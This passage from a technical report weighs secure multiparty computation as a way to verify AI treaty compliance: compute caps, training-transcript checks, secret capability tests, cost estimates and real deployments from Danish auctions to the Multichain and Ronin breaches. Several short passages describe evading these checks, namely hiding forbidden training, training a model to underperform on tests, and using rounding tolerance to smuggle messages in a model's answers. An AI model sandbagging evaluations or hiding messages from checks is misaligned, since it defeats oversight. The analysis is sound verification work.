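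The segments contain A's weights and data, so A won't let B rerun them on B's own machines. Shavit would rerun them in his neutral cluster, and he dismissed training across several parties as too inefficient for large runs. If the parties tried it anyway, A would split the first checkpoint, the data and the second checkpoint into shares for A, B and N. The three would repeat the training steps on the shares, measure the distance between their result and A's second checkpoint, and reveal only a single bit showing whether the two were close enough. No machine outside A would hold the model. But collusion would do more damage than in a cap check, because B and N could pool their shares and reconstruct A's entire model.

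### What researchers have run on shares

Early experiments used tiny networks. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2022), Marcel Keller and Ke Sun trained a four-layer network in MPC to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, at about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). According to *From Models to Services* (2026), this was the first model of that size run in MPC, and most tests still stop at models the size of BERT, with a few hundred million weights at most. SIGMA (2024) reached 13 billion weights using graphics chips and a dealer.

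The record hasn't been broken since. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found none that ran a larger model with all of its weights in use and full protection. Meanwhile, public models passed a trillion weights. The table shows the largest tests of three systems, all with semi-honest parties, and what Das and colleagues project for a model with 405 billion weights.

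| System | Parties | Weights | Time and traffic per generated token | Projection for 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | 3 | 7 billion | 164 seconds, 2.1 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | 2 and a dealer | 13 billion | 38 seconds, 19 GB, plus 419 GB of prepared keys | 6 minutes, 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 2 | 7 billion | 832 seconds, 5.6 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

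Readers can't rank these systems from the table. SIGMA's time excludes preparing and delivering the keys. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues calculate that sending the keys over a 9.4-gigabit link would take about 20 minutes, while the computation would take under two. PUMA's time is for the second token, so it excludes reading the prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes per token for BumbleBee instead of 14, perhaps for a different version or set-up. Das and colleagues found directly comparable published results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, and in that case the developers of one system had deliberately reimplemented the other.

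Without protection, a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds, but on secret shares it would take a thousand to a hundred thousand times as long. The latest improvements reduce that slowdown only slightly. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with 9% to 16% less traffic. Its default setting also treats the weights as public, which A could not accept. Long texts are also rare in these tests. *ENSI* (2025) described inputs of 2,048 tokens as the largest known scale of secure inference, and that was for a model with 700 million weights under homomorphic encryption, not MPC.

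Checking a transcript also requires the backward pass, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) were apparently the first to fine-tune a language model with the backward pass entirely on shares. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model whose roughly 355 million weights were public. One party's training examples were secret, as was the other's adapter, a small add-on of about 131,000 weights in the last eight of the model's 24 layers. The two parties were semi-honest, each had one A100 graphics chip, and both relied on a trusted dealer.

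One training step on 32 short sentences took 60 seconds over a fast local link, and each party sent 25.9 GB. With a round trip of 40 milliseconds and less bandwidth, the same step took 11 minutes. Over the local link, the whole run of 150 steps took 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB of communication. Training all the weights in MPC had taken 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB on other hardware. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which Xie and colleagues used as their main comparison, avoids the backward pass by trying many candidate changes, and took 8.8 hours. That method can't help with a transcript check, because the verifier has to repeat the steps that A took.

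### A lower bound for a large model

A hypothetical model with 120 layers and a width of 16,384 (the number of values that represent each token between layers) would have about 387 billion weights in a standard design. A, B and N are semi-honest and hold both the weights and the text as shares.

Multiplying on shares requires messages, but a sum of many products requires no more of them than a single product. When the parties multiplied 20 by 35, each one split its own result (73, 45 or 10) along a new line. If they need the sum of 16,384 products, each party can add up its 16,384 results first and split only the sum. The traffic of a matrix product therefore depends on how many outputs it has, not on how many multiplications go into them. In each layer, the products with the weights have 9 × 16,384 outputs per token. Four of the nine sets belong to attention, which relates a token to the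 others, and five belong to the "feed-forward" part, which processes each token separately. If each party sends one 8-byte value per output, as efficient three-party protocols allow, the traffic per party is

9 × 16,384 × 120 × 8 bytes ≈ 142 MB per token.

A check on 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, then requires sending 290 GB, which takes 23 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. For a training step with a batch of 4 million tokens, the forward half alone requires about 570 TB, which takes over 12 hours on the same link. The backward half has slightly fewer outputs and adds about 440 TB.

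These figures leave out most of the communication. Attention also compares each token with the ones before it, which roughly doubles the number of outputs for a model with 128 attention heads and texts of 2,048 tokens. The nonlinear functions add even more communication. Between the two feed-forward products, 65,536 values per layer go through a function such as GELU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Over 120 layers, that makes 7.9 million evaluations per token, and each needs at least one comparison. A comparison takes 56 bytes in Baum and Buxbaum's three-party protocol, so the evaluations add 440 MB, three times as much as the matrix products.

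A real GELU takes more than one comparison. Xie and colleagues use two, plus a polynomial of degree seven for inputs between −4 and 4 and a second polynomial that the backward pass needs later. By their totals, each evaluation takes roughly 900 bytes, or 7 GB per token in the hypothetical model. A three-party protocol can probably use fewer bytes than their two-party one, so the actual figure may lie between the last two columns of this table. The table still leaves out attention.

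| | Matrix products only | Plus one comparison per evaluation | Plus GELU at VeilTune's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 142 MB | 0.58 GB | 7.2 GB |
| Check on 2,048 tokens | 290 GB, 23 seconds | 1.2 TB, 1.6 minutes | 15 TB, 20 minutes |
| Forward half of a 4-million-token training step | 570 TB, 12.6 hours | 2.3 PB, 2 days | 29 PB, 27 days |

Das and colleagues project higher figures for a model of similar size, 43 to 188 GB for each generated token, but a pass that reads a long text at once can spread some of its fixed overhead over many tokens.

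At the end of a training step, an optimiser such as Adam updates every weight, which involves a square root and a division. Xie and colleagues' update took 3.3 GB of communication for their 131,000 adapter weights, or 25 kilobytes each. For 387 billion weights, that would be almost 10 PB, which would take another nine days to send over the link. But because Adam treats each weight separately, the parties can check the update on just a few thousand randomly chosen weights.

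Communication rounds add a separate delay. VeilTune's training step needs 1,208 rounds for eight layers, not counting the optimiser, so 120 layers would need about 18,000 at the same rate. If A, B and N are on different continents and each round takes 0.2 seconds, the rounds alone would take about an hour. With all three sets of machines in one building, they would take about 5 seconds. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the amount of text, so the delay adds little to a training step that already takes days. It matters a great deal when a model writes an answer, because each token has to wait for the one before.

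All of this assumes that nobody sends false messages. Only four of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' audit protect against malicious parties, and the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) also found this lack of protection to be a weakness of the field. Such protection is rare partly because it slows comparisons. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) reports that one malicious-secure protocol needs 2 log₂ ℓ + 4 rounds to compare numbers of ℓ bits, or 16 rounds for 64-bit numbers, and the comparisons recur in every layer. If malicious security doubles the traffic, as it did in the filter-and-add query, the 20-minute check takes 40 minutes and the 27 days become almost two months.

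### How many checks are enough

Verifiers can live with slow checks if they need only a few. Suppose a fraction p of A's records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. The chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the total number of records makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so a data centre that handles a billion requests needs no more checks than one that handles a million. A has to commit to all its records before A, B and N jointly draw the sample.

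Checking 300 records of a model in use on shares, with 2,048 tokens per record, would occupy the link for between 2 hours and 4 days. Checking 3,000 would occupy it for between 19 hours and 41 days. Either is tolerable once a year. Checking only the forward passes of 300 training steps would take at least 157 days, and 22 years at VeilTune's GELU rate.

A thousand machines per party, each with its own 100-gigabit connection, would cut the 22 years to about eight days. But A, B and N would each have to run a data centre for the purpose, and N would become one of the world's larger owners of AI chips.

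Sampling also protects a training run less well than the formula implies, because A may need only one false segment. A could train on permitted data up to a certain checkpoint, train on forbidden data for a week, and then claim that a few permitted steps produced the next checkpoint. If the transcript has 1,000 segments, 300 random checks find the false one only 30% of the time. It is better to start with the segments where the weights moved furthest. The squared distance between two checkpoints is a single sum of products, so computing it on shares takes very few messages. However, A would have to hand out shares of every checkpoint, which is 3 PB for each recipient, or about three days on the link. A could also spread the forbidden work over many segments so that none stands out, but random sampling is good at catching that.

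### Results that never quite match

In step 3 of Shavit's scheme, the verifier compares its result with A's checkpoint. The two usually differ a little even if A is honest, because computers round after each addition and so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the two 4s are added first, they make 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

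An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely next token. In training, such differences build up over millions of steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that no outsider can detect tampering by training a model again and comparing hashes.

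That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Cankaya found that a verifier can reproduce the results of ordinary software on NVIDIA chips bit for bit if it knows the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips, and how many requests each pass handled. A program running on ordinary processors then reproduced 71 million intermediate values from one type of chip without error. A few routines did not give reproducible results because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive. These routines are more common in the backward pass, but Cankaya notes that deterministic replacements exist and that frontier developers already prefer them. A treaty could require developers to use these replacements.

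This doesn't help a computation on shares. MPC works with whole numbers, so a fraction such as 3.25 becomes 3.25 × 65,536. The parties can then add up thousands of products without rounding in between, so one message per output is enough. To match an A100 exactly, they would have to imitate its rounding after every eight products, which means 2,048 roundings for a sum of 16,384 products. If each rounding took only as much traffic as a comparison, a single output would need 115 kilobytes instead of 8 bytes, and the 23-second check would take almost four days.

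So the parties have to accept results that are close enough. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) suggests fixing the distance measure and the threshold at the time of the commitment, so nobody can dispute them after a failed check. Allowing small differences can work well for a model in use. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated a model's token choices with the same random seed, over 98% matched. From 300 tokens, they could reliably detect when a provider had secretly quantized the weights to 4 bits to save memory.

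Computing on shares adds its own errors. VeilTune's gradients, which determine how each weight changes, differed from an accurate calculation by 0.54% even after considerable effort. With standard approximations of the nonlinear functions, the relative error rose to 800 million. The tolerance for a training step on shares would therefore have to be at least half a percent, on top of the chips' own noise. A state can exploit that tolerance. Cankaya warns that a prover could use unverifiable rounding differences to hide extra computation or to smuggle messages out in a model's answers.

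Some errors are too large for any tolerance. After each multiplication, the result has twice as many fractional digits as it should, and the quickest fix is for each party to cut the extra digits off its own share. For a value around 1, this fails about once in two billion times, and the result is then off by roughly four billion. Xie and colleagues' protocol detects and skips the affected training steps without revealing which ones. It skipped about 10% of steps on the shortest texts and half on the longest. Keeping the bad steps reduced accuracy on one task from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

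A verifier who has to repeat a particular step can't skip it when rounding fails. A 2,048-token check on the hypothetical model produces about 36 billion outputs, so it would have about 17 rounding failures, and an honest state would fail nearly every check. The parties could use a more careful rounding method, which requires extra messages for every output, or switch to 128-bit numbers, which makes these failures negligible but doubles the 142 MB.

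### Secret tests on secret models

In a transcript check, only one party has secrets, which the others want to see, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities A wants to hide its weights and B wants to hide its questions.

A splits its weights, and B its questions and answer key, into secret shares distributed among A, B and N. Using these shares, the three run the model on each question, count the answers that match the key, and compare the count with a limit. They reveal only the result of that comparison, which is one bit. Most research on private language models already aims to keep both sides' data secret, because cloud companies want to protect their models and their customers want to protect their prompts. Das and colleagues count 49 of 62 systems that hide both, though the model's architecture and the length of the text usually remain visible. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives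 to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists auditing and legal verification among the possible uses.

Suppose the test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 200 tokens each. Sending each recipient its shares of the weights means transferring about 3 TB, which takes four minutes on the 100-gigabit link. Processing the 200,000 tokens then takes at least 38 minutes, or 32 hours at VeilTune's rate for GELU. The model can process all the questions together, so the communication rounds add only an hour even between continents. A test like this looks feasible for a model thirty times as large as any that researchers have run with full protection, if the estimates hold at that size.

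Written answers take much longer. If each token needs 18,000 rounds, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 45 minutes with all the machines in one building and three weeks between continents. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers would need 30 hours in one building. The answers also need marking. A second model running on shares could do this in a similar amount of time, or a person could do it but would then see what A's model wrote.

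The parties must keep the individual answers hidden from B even if the answers look harmless. Xie and colleagues showed why by attacking earlier fine-tuning protocols. Some of these protocols let the owner of the training data see the model's raw scores for each possible answer, and one also revealed internal values. From a single training step on 32 examples, the data owner could build a copy of the other side's adapter. The copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs when the attacker had the internal values, and on about 94% with the scores alone. The attacker followed the protocol throughout and saw only what the protocols' security proofs allowed.

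A single bit reveals much less, but B writes the questions and A can't read them. B could fill the test with variations on one question, such as whether the model knows what a particular classified document says, and set the limit so that the verdict reveals the answer. A could insist that B commit to a larger pool of questions and open a random tenth of them before the test. This would probably expose a pool with many such questions, though B would have to retire the ones it opened.

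A, in turn, can train its model to do badly on an entire subject without knowing the questions. Shavit's list of possible tests includes fine-tuning a model on a task before measuring what it can do, which might restore a suppressed ability. Fine-tuning on shares would resemble Xie and colleagues' experiment, with B's secret examples and A's secret model. But their base model was public, so the data owner could run the first 16 of its 24 layers alone. With secret weights, those layers would also have to run on shares, which would roughly triple the traffic even for a model of the same size.

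Tests in which a model works for hours with a web browser or code editor can't be run on secret shares. The tools have to read the model's commands to carry them out, so whoever runs the tools sees what the model is doing.

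## Systems in use: computations split between institutions

Institutions have used MPC on confidential data since 2008. Most of these computations added up figures, compared totals or matched lists, which is no harder than checking a compute cap. Unlike in benchmark tests, the participants had data they wanted to keep from one another, and officials often had to agree before any data moved.

### Totals that nobody wanted to hold

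In January 2008, Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beet through an MPC auction. The auction needed Danisco, the only company that processed sugar beet in Denmark, because it administered the contracts. But a bid shows how productive a farm is, and Danisco could have used that information in renegotiating the contracts. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes how Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the research project that built the system jointly acted as auctioneer. Each held one Shamir share of every bid, a point on a line, so one party alone could learn nothing, but any two could have combined their shares to read every bid.

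The 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices, about 9 million numbers in total. The three parties added up supply and demand at every price and searched for the price where the two totals met. Each comparison halved the range of possible prices, so about 12 were enough. The parties could publish the result of each comparison because anyone could work it out from the final price.

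The developers did not time the real auction because they felt they should compute only what they had told the farmers about. Test runs on the same three laptops, with random bids for 3,000 bidders, took less than an hour and a half. In the real auction, about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The parties soon ran the auction a second time, and in 2016 *Students and Taxes*, by Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, called it the longest continuously running MPC application. It is unclear whether it still runs.

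Farmers could upload a bid and switch off their computers, which would also suit a treaty with hundreds of data centres. Each farmer's computer chose three short keys and expanded each one into a list of random-looking masks. It then added a mask from every list to each number. Suppose the number is 20 and its masks are 7, 10 and 30, so the farmer uploads 67. Each server receives two of the three keys, and one mask stays hidden from it:

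- Server 1 knows 10 and 30. It computes 67 − 10 × ½ − 30 × ⅔ = 42.
- Server 2 knows 7 and 30. It computes 67 + 7 − 30 × ⅓ = 64.
- Server 3 knows 7 and 10. It computes 67 + 2 × 7 + 10 × ½ = 86.

These are heights of the line 20 + 22x, so the servers now hold ordinary shares of 20, although the farmer sent one masked number instead of three shares. But a single database held all the uploads, including the encrypted keys, so anyone who copied it and later broke the encryption could read every bid. Sugar-beet bids from 2008 are probably worthless now, but a state's compute figures could stay sensitive for decades, so data centres should send their shares over separate links.

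The wage survey in Greater Boston uses even simpler arithmetic. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*, each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party sends the university only the sum of all employers' random numbers, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals. For example, if two employers have totals of 20 and 35 and add 500 and 800, the university receives 520 and 835, which sum to 1,355. It subtracts 1,300 and gets 55. Neither organisation alone can learn an employer's figures, but the two together could recover every employer's figures.

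The survey has run since 2015. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of the area's workforce, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). A new Massachusetts law requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data, and the state has chosen the university to build a statewide version of the survey. Treaty parties could add up chip-hours in the same way, but they would also need the comparison protocol to hide the total.

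### Errors that nobody could see

In 2015, Estonian statisticians used MPC to find out whether students who take jobs are less likely to graduate on time. They had to link tax records with education records, but tax secrecy law was an obstacle. Bogdanov and colleagues at the Estonian company Cybernetica supplied the software, Sharemind. Cybernetica, the state's Information System Authority and the finance ministry's IT centre each ran one of the three servers. The protocol's security depended on all three being semi-honest and no two of them pooling their shares.

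The two government bodies that owned the data uploaded 10.5 million tax records and 623,361 education records as shares. Turning these into a table for analysis took 384 hours of computing over the public internet. In the laboratory, the same work had taken 60 hours on about one and a half times as much synthetic data. Cybernetica moved its server closer to the other two to reduce network delay. The statisticians' internet connection kept failing, which left the servers unable to accept new connections. The hosts restarted them about 25 times, and a restart could take a whole working day because three organisations had to act.

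Ordinary programming mistakes caused more damage than they would have on visible data. The software treated a person's income as missing if either of its two components was blank, so most students appeared to have no income. Repeating the affected steps took six days. Then an analyst ran the old script by mistake, which added another eight days. A third error mixed up codes for whether people were still studying, and the resulting graphs looked plausible enough that nobody noticed until late in the project. Some graphs were still wrong when the hosts deleted their shares on 1 July 2015, as agreed, so the statisticians could no longer correct them.

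In a compute check, blank fields in the reports from one company's data centres could turn into zeros in the same way, giving a false "within the cap" without anyone noticing. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend publishing harmless summaries during the computation as a check. For a treaty, these could include the number of reports received and the number of blank fields. The parties would also have to weigh the risk of keeping the shares against the chance that a state disputes the verdict and needs a second run.

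### What officials asked for

The Estonian team needed more than a year to get approvals. In January 2014, the country's data protection authority decided that the study didn't need a permit, because computing on shares and releasing only statistics did not count as processing personal data. A legal team at the University of Göttingen later agreed, but said lawyers would have to examine each new study, since a badly chosen question could still reveal information about individuals.

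Next, the finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code. It considered the software well made but had nobody who could judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers' reviews of the protocols. That is a weak basis for a treaty, given the flaw that researchers found in a four-party protocol years after its publication. The hosts also signed a contract with the education ministry, promising to compute only the agreed functions, not to collude, and to delete the data by a set date. The tax authority's internal auditors approved releasing the data only after seeing the contracts and the results of a rehearsal on invented data. The real data arrived in March 2015.

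The effort was worthwhile because it produced better data. The tax authority's usual method of anonymising records leaves out people with rare combinations of characteristics. In a parallel study, it removed 10% to 30% of the students, and applying it to the tax records as well would have removed at least 84%. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017) found substantial differences between the two studies' estimates of how many students worked. Cybernetica has since used Sharemind in another study, of pupils with special educational needs, according to its *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study*.

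In Denmark, the main attraction for farmers was probably a cheap national exchange, which they had not had before. About 80% of survey respondents also said it was important to keep their bids confidential. MPC spared Danisco and the growers' association a long negotiation over who could see the bids and who would be responsible for a leak. Neither wanted that responsibility, and Bogetoft and colleagues describe semi-honest security as a way to "choose not to know". The Estonian hosts also considered it important to avoid the legal risks of handling personal data.

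In a treaty between rival states, by contrast, B's intelligence service would be glad to hold A's figures and would not worry about liability. The semi-honest model worked in Denmark and Estonia partly because the institutions involved preferred not to hold the data, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that parties to a treaty would behave the same way.

### A standing service for statistical offices

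Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has designed a permanent system that would let national offices set up a computation without starting from scratch each time. The project, called JOCONDE, ran from April 2024 to March 2026, with Cybernetica as contractor. One planned demonstration was finding people who appear in the population registers of several countries, according to Eurostat's *JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (2025). Matching lists of sold and installed chips is a similar problem.

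In the system described in *JOCONDE D4.1 System Specification and Architecture* (Tali, Kisand and colleagues, 2025), every participant signs a document before a computation starts. The document specifies the algorithm, the data, the computing parties, the recipients and the deadlines. Each computing party enforces its own copy, so Eurostat can't secretly change the computation. The system must also keep the data secret if intruders take over two of the three computing parties, whereas the Danish and Estonian systems could withstand the loss of only one. With three parties, meeting this stronger requirement depends on unproven hardness assumptions, and whether a given computation meets it depends on the MPC software that the participants choose. Each party also runs its part using confidential computing, so an intruder would have to break both the chips' protections and the secret sharing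 to steal the data.

In *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics*, Talviste (2025) expects several suppliers to provide MPC software for JOCONDE. Participants can run one of the computing parties themselves, which lets them stop a computation they no longer trust. This safeguard is useful for statistical offices, but in a treaty it would let a state that had exceeded its cap block the verdict.

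The JOCONDE project ended with a specification and a small prototype, and Cybernetica leaves the production system to future projects. The project's legal study concluded that the design supports compliance with EU data protection law. JOCONDE is evidence that public bodies can agree on detailed rules for joint computation, but the system has not yet faced an attack or a dispute.

### Millions of iris codes

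World, a project that issues digital identities, photographs people's irises to prevent anyone from registering twice. It converts each iris into a string of bits and counts the positions where a new string differs from each stored one. Computing this count on secret shares takes no more messages than one multiplication, because the count is a single sum of products. The parties then compare the hidden count with a limit, as in a cap check.

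In May 2024, World converted its iris codes into secret shares and said it had deleted the old database, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*. The article suggests that legal pressure was part of the reason. Outsiders have to take the deletion on trust, as they would in a treaty. The first version used two computing parties. By November 2024, when Least Authority's *World* (2024) reported on a security audit, the system used three parties and a new sharing method that lets two of the three restore a code.

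A 2025 version of World ID's iris-matching system can make up to 50 million comparisons a second on H100 graphics chips, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). At that speed, checking one new iris against 10 million stored ones takes a fifth of a second. Four institutions operated the system in June 2025: the engineering company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* notes that World's own organisations run none of the servers.

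Secure multiparty computation is therefore probably fast enough to compare large numbers of secret records under a treaty, as long as each comparison is simple. World has also shown that institutions on three continents can run such a system together, although they run it for a client whose success doesn't threaten any of them.

### Drawing an inspection sample

Sampling requires random numbers that neither the prover nor the verifier can control, which are simpler to produce than a verdict. The drand network, run by independent organisations, has published such numbers since 2019 and was still issuing a new one every few seconds in 2025. Its founders include the internet company Cloudflare, the University of Chile and the Swiss university EPFL.

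The members of drand hold shares of a signing key. In each round, they jointly sign the round's number, and a hash of the signature becomes that round's random number. Each message has only one valid signature. Schnorr signatures would not work here because the signers pick a one-time number k and could keep trying new values until they liked the result.

With the earlier key of 42, A, B and N hold the shares 55, 68 and 81. Suppose the round's number hashes to 5. Each party multiplies its share by 5, which gives 73, 37 and 1 modulo 101. Any two of these restore 8, which is 5 × 42 modulo 101. No party can steer the result, and one that drops out can't stop the other two. (With plain numbers, anyone could divide 73 by 5 to find A's share. To prevent this, drand uses an elliptic curve, on which nobody is publicly known to be able to do that division in practice. After the disclosures of 5 December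 2026, a treaty should check that assumption before relying on it.)

To select ten of 1,000 training segments, A would first commit to its whole transcript. The parties would then take the number from a round after the commitment, hash it with each number from 1 to 10, and convert each hash into a segment number, skipping repeats. Anyone could repeat the calculation to confirm the choice.

If enough members colluded, they could still calculate future numbers. If A and N did this, A would know which segments B was going to check and could falsify the others. Nobody would notice, because the published numbers would be correct.

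B can protect itself by committing to a secret random string before A commits to the transcript. After A commits, B reveals the string, and the parties add it to every hash. A can't predict the sample without B's string, and B can't steer it unless B has enough allies among the signers. B could refuse to reveal the string if it disliked the sample, but it would then lose its check.

The parties could also replace drand with a random number that they create and open in the same way as their masks. That works with three parties if at most one is dishonest. With only two, the last to reveal its contribution can quit before doing so, which is the problem Cleve proved unavoidable.

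### How close these cases come to a treaty

| System | Largest harmless coalition | Who wrote the software | Where the share holders are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction | 1 of 3 | A share holder | Denmark |
| Boston survey | 1 of 2 | A share holder | United States |
| Estonian study | 1 of 3 | A share holder | Estonia |
| World, 2024 version | 1 of 3 | World and its contractors | Several countries |
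| JOCONDE (design) | 2 of 3 | Several suppliers | European Union |

In Denmark, Boston and Estonia, one of the parties holding shares of the data had also written the software, so a hidden flaw could have exposed everyone's data without any collusion. In Estonia, the finance ministry's IT centre first compiled the programs from source code it had reviewed, but for the rest of the project Cybernetica delivered compiled programs to all the hosts. Rival states could not accept this arrangement, and would ideally use independently written versions.

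The Danish and Estonian systems had no protection against a computing party that sent false messages. The wage survey, as Boston University describes it, has none either. If the third party sent the wrong sum, the university would publish a wrong wage gap. In each case the share holders were subject to the same courts, so a contract against collusion could be enforced. No court would have comparable power over both the United States and China if they signed a treaty.

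Participants also had little reason to lie. Kim Borman, who heads the council behind the Boston survey, says employers trust it because it does "not point fingers at them". A treaty verdict, by contrast, is meant to identify violators, and a state over its cap would gain by corrupting the result.

Satellite operators' position is the most similar to that of rival states. They need to know whether two satellites might collide but often keep the exact orbits secret. RAND's *Achieving higher-fidelity conjunction analyses using cryptography to improve information sharing*, a 2014 study for the US Air Force, explains that such data could reveal a satellite's vulnerabilities. The study examined whether MPC could calculate the risk of collision without revealing the orbits. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, assigned several teams of cryptographers to the idea in 2010, according to Scientific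 American.

The calculation is harder than a cap check because it involves square roots and exponentials of numbers that differ enormously in size. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, therefore extended Sharemind to handle numbers in scientific notation. To add 3.2 × 10⁵ and 4.1 × 10³, a person shifts the second number by two places so that the exponents match. Parties who hold only shares can't see which exponent is larger, so they have to compare and shift hidden values for every addition, whereas adding shared whole numbers requires no messages. The calculation was still feasible. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) took up the same problem in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*.

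An operator could misuse such a system by entering invented orbits and looking for high collision probabilities, which would reveal where another operator's satellite was. Operators would therefore need a limit on queries, as treaty members would. But both operators lose if their satellites collide, so they have a much better reason to enter true figures than a state hiding a breach does.

Despite that shared interest, adoption has been slow. Cybernetica demonstrated a collision check on Sharemind in 2015. Ten years later, Cybernetica (2025) used a brochure to promote a successor, ShareSat, to makers of collision-avoidance software. In 2026, Petersen and Butler, who study satellites that manoeuvre close to one another, still described MPC's suitability for use in space as largely unexplored. No operator is publicly known to rely on MPC for collision warnings.

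## Case reports: shared keys and neutral suppliers that failed

The institutions that held shares in Denmark, Estonia and Boston were separate. In other systems, one person or company controlled enough of the supposedly separate parties to make the split useless. Two of the best-documented cases come from cryptocurrency, where missing money revealed the failure.

### Twenty-one nodes under one account

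Multichain moved cryptocurrency between blockchains by locking a user's coins on one chain and issuing matching tokens on another. It split the keys to the locked coins among 21 computers, called nodes, and any 11 of them could jointly sign a withdrawal with a threshold signature.

Before the collapse, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 reviewed this arrangement for users of another cryptocurrency project in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*. They noted that seven security firms had audited the code and that members of Multichain's own team ran many of the nodes. They also knew that the nodes had moved users' coins without asking them, but still concluded that no single entity could steal the deposits, because a thief would need 11 nodes. One customer, the Fantom Foundation, later told a court that Multichain's user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control", according to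 the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024).

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The node operators then found they had lost access to their servers. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to, according to the company's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The Block reported that engineers regained access on 4 June with information from his home computer.

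On 7 July, somebody moved more than $127 million out of Multichain's wallets. Two days later, Zhaojun's sister transferred another $220 million to wallets she controlled, saying she wanted to protect it. Police detained her on 13 July, and the company shut down the next day. Multichain couldn't say who had taken the first sum. More than two years later, liquidators were still trying to recover $63 million of it, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025).

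The court took its facts mainly from Fantom, because Multichain never appeared in court to contest them. But Multichain acknowledged the decisive point, the single cloud account, in its own statement. Whoever controlled that account could use all 21 nodes and lock out the people who were supposed to run them.

An inspector could easily have missed this, because in April 2023 each operator could presumably have logged in to a node and shown that it worked. To find the problem, the inspector would have had to ask who else could log in and who could revoke the operator's access. Mikko Ohtamaa, a security researcher quoted in DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it's ceasing operations*, thinks that outsiders could easily have discovered the dependence on one account, and that audits should cover the legal entities behind the keys as well as the code.

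Under a treaty, N might rent its server from a cloud company in A. If that company can read the server's memory, A's government may be able to get N's share through a court order. A would then hold two of the three shares without bribing anyone at N.

### Four keys and a forgotten permission

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, withdrawals through the bridge connecting it to Ethereum needed signatures from five of nine validators. Each validator held its own complete key, so this was not MPC, but the bridge's security also depended on an attacker being unable to control five separate parties.

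The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and worked their way through the company's systems to those four. They got the fifth signature from a validator run by the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the Axie DAO had let it sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission, so anyone inside Sky Mavis's systems could obtain five signatures.

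On 23 March, the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed coin, together worth about $622 million according to Fortune (2022). The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money. The theft of a share of a treaty figure would be harder to notice, because the thief would copy the share and leave the original in place. Sky Mavis could also promise to repay its users, but a treaty figure can't be made secret again once a rival state has learned it.

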